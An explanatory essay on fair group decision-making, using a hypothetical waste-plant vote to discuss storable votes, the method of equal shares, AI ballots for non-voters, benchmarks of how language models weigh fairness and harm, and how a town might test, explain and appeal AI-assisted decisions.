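The 55 still have more votes in total, 330 against 270. If they knew how the 45 would vote, they could each cast one, two and three votes on the three issues and win them all. An AI that helps residents plan their votes should therefore keep each group's plans from the other.

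Suppose the town gives each resident ten votes to use across ten decisions, and one decision is whether to build the full plant (A) or the plant with filters (B). If the far residents each cast one vote on every decision, the near residents can win two decisions by each casting four votes on both, which gives them 100 votes to 75 each time. Or they can each cast all ten votes on the plant, 250 in total. The far residents would then need to cast four votes each to get A, which is worth only 2 points more to them than B.

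*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested whether people can use such a system. In the experiment, 182 students at two Californian universities voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote per proposal and two or three bonus votes. A computer drew a random value for each proposal, up to 100 for or against, and students earned money when a vote went their way. They saw each value only when the proposal came up.

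The table shows how well each system should work in theory. A score of 100 means the side with more at stake always wins, and 0 means a coin toss settles every disagreement.

| Group size | Ordinary votes | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80.4 to 85.7 | 80.7 |
| 6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 |

The students' results matched these predictions almost perfectly, so storable votes helped groups of two and six but not groups of three. Few students worked out the best number of votes to cast, which requires guessing how everyone else will vote now and later. But nearly all of them cast more votes when they had more at stake, which was enough to produce the predicted results.

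Those students could be in the majority on one proposal and the minority on the next. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman ran further experiments in which the same people were always in the minority. The minority won some of the time, mainly when it cared a lot and the majority cared little, and total earnings stayed close to the predictions. Mistakes hurt minority members more, because the majority usually had enough votes to win anyway. Good advice on when to use votes should therefore help a minority most.

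In the California simulations in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019), quadratic voting gave minorities more wins than storable votes and produced higher average welfare, but it also led to more minority wins in which the majority lost more than the minority gained.

### When later wins can't make up for a loss

All these calculations add up a person's results across decisions, so a win on parks can cancel out a loss on roads. That is reasonable when the losses are small or the town can reverse them. But if the full plant permanently damages the lungs of the neighbour with asthma, winning the next nine decisions won't repair them.

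The wins may also go to the wrong people. The residents near the plant could, as a group, win two or three decisions out of ten while the neighbour with asthma bears most of the harm from one they lose. If the decisions come one at a time, she may have used up her votes on a bus route before she hears about the plant. The town should separately handle threats of serious, permanent harm, for example through a veto limited to health, and share out wins only across the remaining decisions.

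### How the method of equal shares works

A city can share out wins within a single budget, because the budget pays for many projects. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects for part of a city's budget and vote on them. Most cities then fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out.

Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 euros to spend on projects that cost 20,000 euros each. Seventy-five residents all support the same five projects, and the other 25 all support a sixth. If the projects with the most votes are funded, the majority gets all five of its projects and the other 25 residents get nothing.

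The method of equal shares gives each resident an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out these steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Drop any project whose supporters can't afford it with their combined money.
3. Count the supporters of each remaining project. A supporter with no money left counts as zero, and one who can't pay an equal share of the cost counts as a fraction.
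4. Fund the project with the highest count, and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
5. Repeat from step 2 until nobody can afford another project.

In the example, each resident starts with 1,000 euros.

| Project funded | Cost to each supporter | Left for each of the 75 | Left for each of the 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority's first | €266.67 | €733.33 | €1,000 |
| Majority's second | €266.67 | €466.67 | €1,000 |
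| Majority's third | €266.67 | €200 | €1,000 |
| Minority's project | €800 | €200 | €200 |

After three projects, the 75 have 15,000 euros left between them, which is too little for a fourth. The 25 can afford their one project and have 5,000 euros left. The town has spent 80,000 euros and needs another rule for the remaining 20,000.

*Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* recommends raising everyone's starting amount a little at a time and running the method again until the real budget is used up or the next increase would overspend it. In the example, the 75 residents in the majority can afford a fourth project once each person starts with 1,067 euros. They then get four projects and the minority gets one, so 75% of the residents decide how to spend 80% of the money.

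The town could also carry the leftover money forward each year and record whose it was. After four years, the 25 would have enough for one extra project and the 75 enough for three. The majority would have 15 projects and the minority 5, exactly in proportion to their numbers. With the standard completion rule, the split over four years would be 16 to 4.

A group still has to be large enough to pay for a project. If the minority had 16 members and the majority 84, the standard completion rule would fund all five of the majority's projects. One resident who needed a ramp costing 20,000 euros could not get it funded without other people's support.

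### Results from cities

Wieliczka in Poland was the first city to use the method, in April 2023. Aarau in Switzerland followed in June and Świecie in Poland in September. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with what the standard count would have funded.

| City | Projects on the ballot | Funded by equal shares | Standard count |
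|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wieliczka | 64 | 30 | 23 |
| Aarau | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Świecie | 22 | 17 | 9 |

The method funds more projects mainly by rejecting expensive ones. In Aarau, it rejected the third most popular project, a "Wild bees' paradise" that would have used 40% of the budget. Funding more projects doesn't necessarily bring more benefit, because this comparison counts a large park the same as a bench. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) also found that in past elections the method would often have dropped one of the four most popular projects.

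The number of people left with nothing is a better test of how minorities fare. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, a report by Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues on Wieliczka's vote, found that 18% of the 6,586 voters got none of the projects they supported. Under the standard count, 28% would have got none, and the southern part of the municipality would have had no project.

Wieliczka's completion rule more than doubled each voter's starting amount, though, from 151 to 313 złoty, because about half the voters supported only one project and many couldn't use their money. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* warns that large increases give some voters much more influence than others, and suggests asking people to support several projects. Aarau had each voter divide ten points among at least three projects.

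In Aarau's surveys, 54% of respondents preferred equal shares to the standard count before the vote, and 80% did afterwards. By the end of 2024, the city had completed 9 of the 17 winning projects and extended the deadline for 5. The other 3 proved impossible, mainly for practical or financial reasons.

Sharing influence can reduce the total benefit. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, recalculated 35 of the city's votes and found that equal shares did better on every measure of fairness studied but slightly reduced total voter satisfaction. The loss could be larger if residents had designed their projects for equal shares and would have asked for bigger ones under the old method.

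### AI representatives for people who don't vote

Only 1,703 of Aarau's 14,310 eligible voters voted. In their study of simulated voters, published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether AI could make up for missing votes. The study covers 363 simulated elections: 135 based on Aarau's actual vote, 207 on an earlier survey there, and 21 on US national elections. The published version added GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 to the older models.

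The test of missing votes worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 252 people who had voted in Aarau and completed surveys before and after. They used the answers to identify people who resembled typical non-voters because they had little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions.
2. They removed between a quarter and all of those people's ballots and recalculated the winners.
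3. They had a language model fill in some or all of the missing ballots.
4. They compared both results with the original one.

They measured how much of the damage the AI ballots repaired:

recovery = (match with AI ballots − match without them) ÷ (1 − match without them)

If missing votes reduced the match with the original result from 100% to 80%, and AI ballots raised it to 90%, the ballots would have recovered half of the loss.

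The models predicted individual ballots poorly, but their group results were much closer to the human results. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, the match averaged 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than under the standard count. When the researchers compared the same number of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

Replacing 94 of the 126 people with little interest in politics recovered up to 50% more of the lost match than replacing people at random. The choice of voting rule mattered less here. The proportional rules recovered on average 7.5% more than the standard count, or 6.7% more when the number of winners was the same.

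These results may not apply to real non-voters, because everyone in the test had voted and answered two surveys. Much of the stability came from equal shares itself, which tends to fund cheap projects whoever votes. Majumdar and colleagues found that equal shares without any help from AI kept 84% of the winning projects when 80% of voters were missing.

A small group can still lose everything through low turnout. In the example with six projects, if 11 of the 25 minority residents didn't vote, equal shares with the standard completion rule would fund all five of the majority's projects. AI ballots that accurately predicted those 11 votes would save the minority's project. But a model that gave the 11 the town's most common opinions would add votes for the majority, and a good average match with the original results wouldn't reveal this error. Asking the 11 people to vote would be much safer.

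### WeBuildAI

An earlier system, WeBuildAI, used models of people's values to make a long series of decisions. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented it in 2019 after developing it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff had different views on who should get a donation.

Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and software learned how much weight each person gave to factors such as distance, poverty and the time since the last donation. They could also write their own scoring rules. For each new donation, each person's model ranked the recipients, a Borda count combined the rankings, and a staff member chose from a short list.

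Including the time since the last donation helps to share out wins among the organisations receiving food, because one that keeps missing out moves up the list. But it doesn't share influence among the people whose values the system combines, so someone whose priorities differed from everyone else's could be outvoted on every donation.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) later applied the idea to medicine, where it may be impossible to make up for a lost turn. Habermolt, another later project, uses agents that rely on interviews, so they can take account of reasons that a fixed list of factors would miss.

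### Counting votes against a project

Most participatory budgets record only support, so a resident who would be harmed by a project looks the same as one who doesn't care. In Warsaw, residents of a large housing estate protested against a playground that had won funding this way. The Polish city of Sopot once let people vote against projects and subtracted those votes from the votes in favour.

*Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows why subtracting objections from support isn't enough. In its example, 100 people choose 10 items from a list of 27. Sixty people like 17 of the items, and the other 40 oppose 7 of those 17. The 40 like the 10 items outside the 17, and the 60 don't mind them.

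| Method | Liked by the 60, unopposed | Liked by the 60, opposed by the 40 | Liked by the 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count support, with ties going to the opposed items | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Subtract opposition from support | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares with an opposition tax | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Subtraction spares the 40 the items they oppose but gives them nothing they like. The opposition tax makes an item more expensive for its supporters by multiplying its price by:

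supporters ÷ (supporters − opponents)

The opposed items cost 60 ÷ 20 = 3 times as much as the others, so the 60 spend their money elsewhere. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that this version of equal shares guarantees large enough groups a share of the items they like and a limit on the items they oppose. An item can win only if it has more supporters than opponents.

The tax treats blocking an item as separate from getting one. Kraiczy and colleagues also consider rules under which blocking an item counts as a win and uses up influence. They think these rules suit choices between statements, such as when about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for an AI model in a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. For budgets, they prefer to keep blocking and getting items separate, because people who have stopped a harmful project still need a share of the useful ones.

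Charging voters for opposing an option can also waste their influence. Suppose three people want b and oppose a, two people want c, and only one option can win. Under one such rule, the three use up their money blocking a, which nobody supports, and c wins. If they had ignored a, b would have won. One remedy is to charge voters for blocking an option only if it would otherwise have won.

Kraiczy and colleagues designed the tax for items of equal cost, but the town could apply it to its budget by multiplying the cost of each project that residents oppose. If the 25 minority residents opposed one of the majority's projects, its price would rise from 20,000 to 30,000 euros, and the 75 majority residents would choose their other projects first.

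However, the majority can vote against projects too. If 25 of its 75 members opposed the minority's only project, the project would have as many opponents as supporters and couldn't win. Even six opponents would raise its price to 26,316 euros, more than the 25,000 its supporters start with. Residents might oppose a project to free up money for their own, so the town should ask opponents for a reason and count only opposition based on harm.

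The tax also reflects the number of opponents but not how much each would lose. If 75 people supported a project and only the neighbour with asthma opposed it, the price would rise by about 1.4%, to 20,270 euros, whether the project spoiled her view or put her in hospital. The town would therefore need to check projects for serious harm before putting them on the ballot.

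## Checking how the AI weighs objections and whether the losers accept the result

Suppose the town sets aside every formal rule and asks a language model which plant to build. Any recommendation will favour some residents over others, so it implies a weighting of gains and losses even if nobody chose one. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed AI system as a social choice function, which turns people's preferences into a decision, in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They note that developers usually combine stakeholders' preferences only implicitly, if at all. A town that has settled on a rule still needs to check that the AI follows it.

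### How models share out work

In the tests for *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, 20 models each assigned work to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of very different ability. The tests used 63 sequences of 50 questions. A correct answer earned a reward, and longer answers cost more, so giving the work to the most capable recipients brought the highest return. The researchers measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same amount of work and 1 when one recipient gets it all. The score is equality multiplied by return.

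| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Simple rule: choose among those with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

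Both simple rules outperformed every model, and 15 of the 20 models scored below random choice. The researchers call the models utilitarian, but that seems too generous. GPT-5-High shared the work very unequally and still achieved only about a third of the second rule's return. This is partly because several leading models relied more on the ability ratings they were given at the start than on the recipients' actual results. A town that knows what balance it wants would do better to write it down as a rule than to rely on a model.

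Small changes to the instructions also changed who got the work. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal sharing, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised equality by 0.08 on average but reduced the return. Newer models have replaced all 20 that were tested, and no person gained or lost anything in these tests. But the result suggests that a council could change how its AI treats a minority just by asking for shorter answers.

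### How the question changes the standard of fairness

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people. Each person or model played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and learned what each item was worth to them. Some then said whether their share was acceptable. Others chose whether to keep their share or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair. The table shows how often the people and the models judged their share fair.

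| Participant | "Is your share acceptable?" | "Keep or swap?" |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |

GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4-14B, a much smaller model. The models nearly always accepted a share if there was no other pirate's share they would prefer. They were much less willing than people to accept a share that met only a weaker standard. An AI this strict could harm the resident it represents by turning down a payment she would have accepted.

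The models also took more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. Most models never made themselves worse off to help another pirate, but a substantial fraction of people did. An AI standing in for the far residents might therefore miss those who would give up 2 points to spare a neighbour 5.

Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total or whether another pirate had done better. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless they already had the best share. In the waste plant case, an AI might therefore apply a different standard of fairness when asked whether the near residents could accept the plant with filters (B) than when asked whether they would rather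 have the smaller plant (C). Han and colleagues advise designers to choose the question deliberately and have the model report which standard it used.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Other researchers have tested models with moral dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path.

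In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 7. On statements that justified harming innocent people for a greater good, the public's average was 3.31, compared with 2.04 for GPT-4 and 1.53 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most models agreed more than the public did that people should help strangers impartially, even if it means personal sacrifice. The larger models were closer to the public on this, and some of them agreed less than the public did.

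A later test, *CORDA* (2026), found a similar reluctance to cause direct harm in ten models. When saving more people required pushing a bystander, nine of the ten tended towards doing nothing in over half the runs, even when their instructions required the push. A town therefore can't assume that a model told to minimise total harm will do so.

This reluctance may not help the near residents either. The man on the footbridge dies because someone uses him to stop the trolley, while the near residents' losses are a side effect of a plant built for other reasons. They are more like the person on the side track, who dies if someone pulls the lever. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) reports that four older OpenAI models, given a full description of the lever case, chose to pull the lever 94% to 100% of the time. So a model that refuses to push the man off the footbridge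 could still recommend the full plant (A).

A team of AI agents may also accept more harm than one model would alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs and groups of three. After six rounds, the copies rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable than the model had alone, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. All six models shifted this way, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not shift significantly when the harm was indirect.

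Human groups also become more willing to harm one person to help many. Earlier research attributed this to closer attention to consequences, whereas the AI groups seemed to give less weight to moral rules or to treat friends and strangers more equally. These six models are now out of date, but a town that uses several agents should still test them together as well as separately.

### When the wording decides the answer

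Himmelreich's results also show that a single question can reveal little. When he mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked, "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes only 14% of the time. When he described the case in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99% to 100% of the time. Most of the difference came from refusals and unclear answers, which made up 69% of the replies to the first question. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had said yes to that question 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model.

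Newer models seem steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten scenarios came in two wordings, and each model gave the same verdict on both in at least nine of them. The models also agreed closely with one another overall, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

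But on the 21 scenarios where at least one model disagreed with the rest, agreement was only 0.08. Madur chose these scenarios because the models disagreed, so a low figure was expected. It still means a town's choice of model could decide a contested case. Letting the models reason for longer seemed to increase agreement, but the improvement was too uncertain to rely on.

### Training an AI to win votes

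Instead of choosing a rule for the AI, developers could train it to propose whatever most people will vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this with an investment game for four players. Each player received coins every round, and in most games one player received more than the other three. Players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a referee divided it among them. The researchers designed an AI referee as follows:

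1. They recorded people playing and trained neural networks to play and vote in the same way.
2. They trained the AI to divide the fund in whatever way won the most votes from these simulated players.
3. New groups of people played under the AI's scheme and a rival scheme, then voted for the one they preferred.

The AI's scheme won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against paying players in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5% against rewarding them for the fraction of their own coins they contributed. It favoured poorer players who contributed generously, and paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half their coins.

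The minority in this game was the one rich player, who had some power over the others. The researchers trained another referee on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this referee paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. 57.2% of participants preferred the original AI scheme to this one.

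The residents near the waste plant have no such power, because the full plant would work whether or not they cooperated. An AI trained to win votes would recommend the full plant, the same outcome as under majority rule. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest building protections into the training objective, much as laws protect minorities.

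*HCMD-zero* (2022) describes a more general version that needs no rival schemes during training and no assumptions about what participants value. This version still trains on votes, so a permanent minority faces the same danger.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings instead. In each round, it gave four players money from a shared pool, and they could keep it or return some. The returned money grew by 40%. Total earnings were about 150% higher than under the best of three simple rules, one that paid players in proportion to what they had returned. The Gini coefficient also fell, from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2. The AI often cut off players who returned little, but usually let them back in soon afterwards. A simpler scheme based on the AI's behaviour was easier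 to explain, worked about as well and was more popular.

Aiming for the largest total probably produced fairly equal results because the pool depended on people continuing to pay in. The waste plant doesn't depend on the residents nearby in this way, so the same aim protects them less.

### Changing one thing at a time

A town can find out how a model weighs objections by changing one feature of the case at a time:

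1. Give the model the original figures for the waste plant and ask for a recommendation 100 times, in separate conversations. With 100 answers, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way.
2. Reduce the number of near residents from 25 to 10, keeping the town at 100 people.
3. Go back to 25 near residents, and change what each of them would lose under B from 4 points to 10, then to 1.
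4. Restore the original figures and change only the wording. For example, list the plans in reverse order, ask for a shorter answer or change the near residents' nationality.
5. Repeat the test on another day, and count refusals separately.

The next table shows what five of the rules would recommend. The row for limited aggregation uses a threshold of one half.

| Rule | Original case | 10 near residents | B costs each near resident 10 | B costs each near resident 1 |
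|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A | A | A | A |
| Largest total | B | A | C | B |
| Limited aggregation | C | C | C | B |
| Proportional veto core | B | A | B | B |
| Maximin | D | D | D | D |

Each rule produces a different row, so the model's answers are good evidence of which rule, if any, its behaviour resembles. In the original case, a model that recommends B could be maximising the total or following the proportional veto core. If it switches to C when the loss under B rises to 10 points, it is responding to the size of the loss, which does not affect the veto core.

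The changes in step 4 wouldn't alter the recommendation under any of these rules. If reversing the list affects the model's answer more than a tenfold change in the near residents' loss does, the town shouldn't let the model weigh the objections. The town should also write all the versions before it sees any answers. Otherwise, anyone who tries enough wordings may find one that supports the plan they already wanted.

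A model that fails this test may still be useful for estimating gains and losses from residents' submissions, and ordinary software can then apply the chosen rule to those estimates. The town can test the estimates in the same way. For example, if the neighbour with asthma describes the same symptoms in broken English, the model's estimate of her loss should stay the same.

### What made people accept a decision they opposed

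Even a sound recommendation will disappoint some people. Losers' consent means that those people still accept the decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested whether AI could increase losers' consent. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, considering race and gender in hiring, and giving domestic applicants strong priority over foreign ones.

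The experiment varied two things independently, which produced four groups of 42 to 48 people. About half the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work. About half, chosen separately, saw an interactive map of other participants after voting. The map placed each person by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal and how relevant their experience was. Users had to open the profiles of three people with low, medium and high predicted support, which included clips of those people speaking. On average, users explored four profiles and listened for six minutes.

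Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the map affected people who hadn't had the interview.

| Outcome | Effect of the map |
|---|---:|
| Felt they had learned about the topic | +0.93 |
| Understood how the group reached the decision | +0.77 |
| Trusted the process | +0.71 |
| Were willing to abide by the decision | +0.34 |
| Felt heard | +0.29 |
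| Changed their support for the policies | +0.10 |

The first three effects are large and clear. The evidence is weaker for willingness to abide by the decision and for feeling heard, and policy views did not clearly change. People who saw the map also rated others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but were not reliably more curious about them or more willing to talk to them.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust. It also weakened the map's effect, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. The map might therefore do little for the residents near the waste plant, who will have spent the most time explaining their objections.

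In 22 follow-up interviews, participants wanted to know who had voted for what and why a proposal had passed or failed. Some also wanted a chance to amend the proposal or vote again. One participant said that majority support alone was "not a reason". Another would honour a decision but wanted to be free to protest and write letters. Participants generally wanted AI to collect and summarise views, but people to make the final decision.

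The experiment can't separate the effects of the map's parts, such as the voices, the life stories and the spread of opinion. People who saw neither the map nor the interview received little more than the result, so almost any explanation might have been an improvement. The decisions were also simulated, so nobody's wages or job prospects depended on them.

### Why acceptance is not proof of fairness

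The same experiment gives a good reason not to judge a decision by how many people accept it. Fulay and colleagues decided in advance that each participant would lose, and chose which profiles to show so that average support on the map matched that result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recording reassured them. The map increased trust even though the majority it showed, unlike the voices, wasn't real.

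This was a reasonable way to study how people respond to losing. But a council could use the same method to win support for a plan it had already chosen. It could play moving stories from residents who live far from the plant, show a sympathetic crowd, and then build the full plant with fewer complaints, without reducing anyone's loss.

Talking with an AI could also change what people are willing to accept. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that talking with a model given a particular moral outlook shifted people's agreement with policies such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. If the AI that recommends a plan also explains it to the people who would lose from it, their later approval is weak evidence that the plan was fair.

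People may also accept a bad decision because they are used to losing or don't have time to fight it. Others may reject a fair one, as when a resident who lives far from the plant demands the full plant and gets the plant with filters. Low acceptance is therefore a reason to look for a mistake, but high acceptance shouldn't end the review of a case where someone faces serious harm.

### What to tell an overruled objector

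Suppose the council chooses the plant with filters because it has the largest total gain. It owes each near resident a reply that she can check, which should include:

- her objection in her own words, with the AI's estimate of her loss and the evidence behind it;
- the plans that would have been better for her, and why the council rejected them;
- the rule that decided between the plans, who chose it and when;
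- the facts that would have changed the result;
- any payment or protection she will receive;
- how to appeal, by what date, and the name of the person responsible for the decision.

For example, the reply might say that the plant with filters will cost her an estimated 400 euros a year, while the smaller plant would have left her 100 euros better off than today. The council chose the filters because they gave the 100 residents a total gain of 350 points, compared with 325 for the smaller plant. If the near residents' average loss had been more than 500 euros a year, the smaller plant would have won. She could then ask her neighbours whether 400 euros is a fair estimate, which would be more useful to her than an assurance that the council had considered every view. If the town had used the proportional veto core, the reply could instead say that blocking the plan would have taken 41 residents.

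The council should take these reasons from the rule and the figures it used, because asking a model afterwards to explain its recommendation is less reliable. In Madur's tests, each model named the ethical theory behind its verdict. When Madur turned on extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict in 1% of scenarios but named a different theory in 9%. If a model can give different justifications for the same verdict, its justification is weak evidence of how it reached that verdict.

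### Appeal and human review

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) says that a named person must answer for each policy decision a model contributes to, and can't pass that responsibility to the model. This gives people affected by a policy someone to hold to account, but it helps them little if that person can't change the decision or doesn't understand how the AI reached its recommendation.

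An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. The reviewer should read the resident's own submission before the AI's summary, since the summary may contain the mistake. Some appeals will concern facts, such as a loss the AI recorded wrongly or a plan it overlooked. The reviewer can correct such errors and apply the rule again. If a resident objects to the rule itself, the elected council should answer, because the choice between maximizing the total benefit and protecting the worst off is political.

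The town should have a person review every case in which the AI estimates a severe loss, even if no one appeals, because someone who is ill or works long hours may miss the deadline. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the other cases, since the AI may have mistaken a severe loss for a mild one.

The town should finish these reviews before construction starts, because a successful appeal can do much less once the plant is running. After the plant opens, officials should measure the smell, traffic and health effects and compare them with the AI's estimates. If residents near the plant turn out to lose 10 points each instead of 4, the council should reopen the decision, even if nobody has complained.
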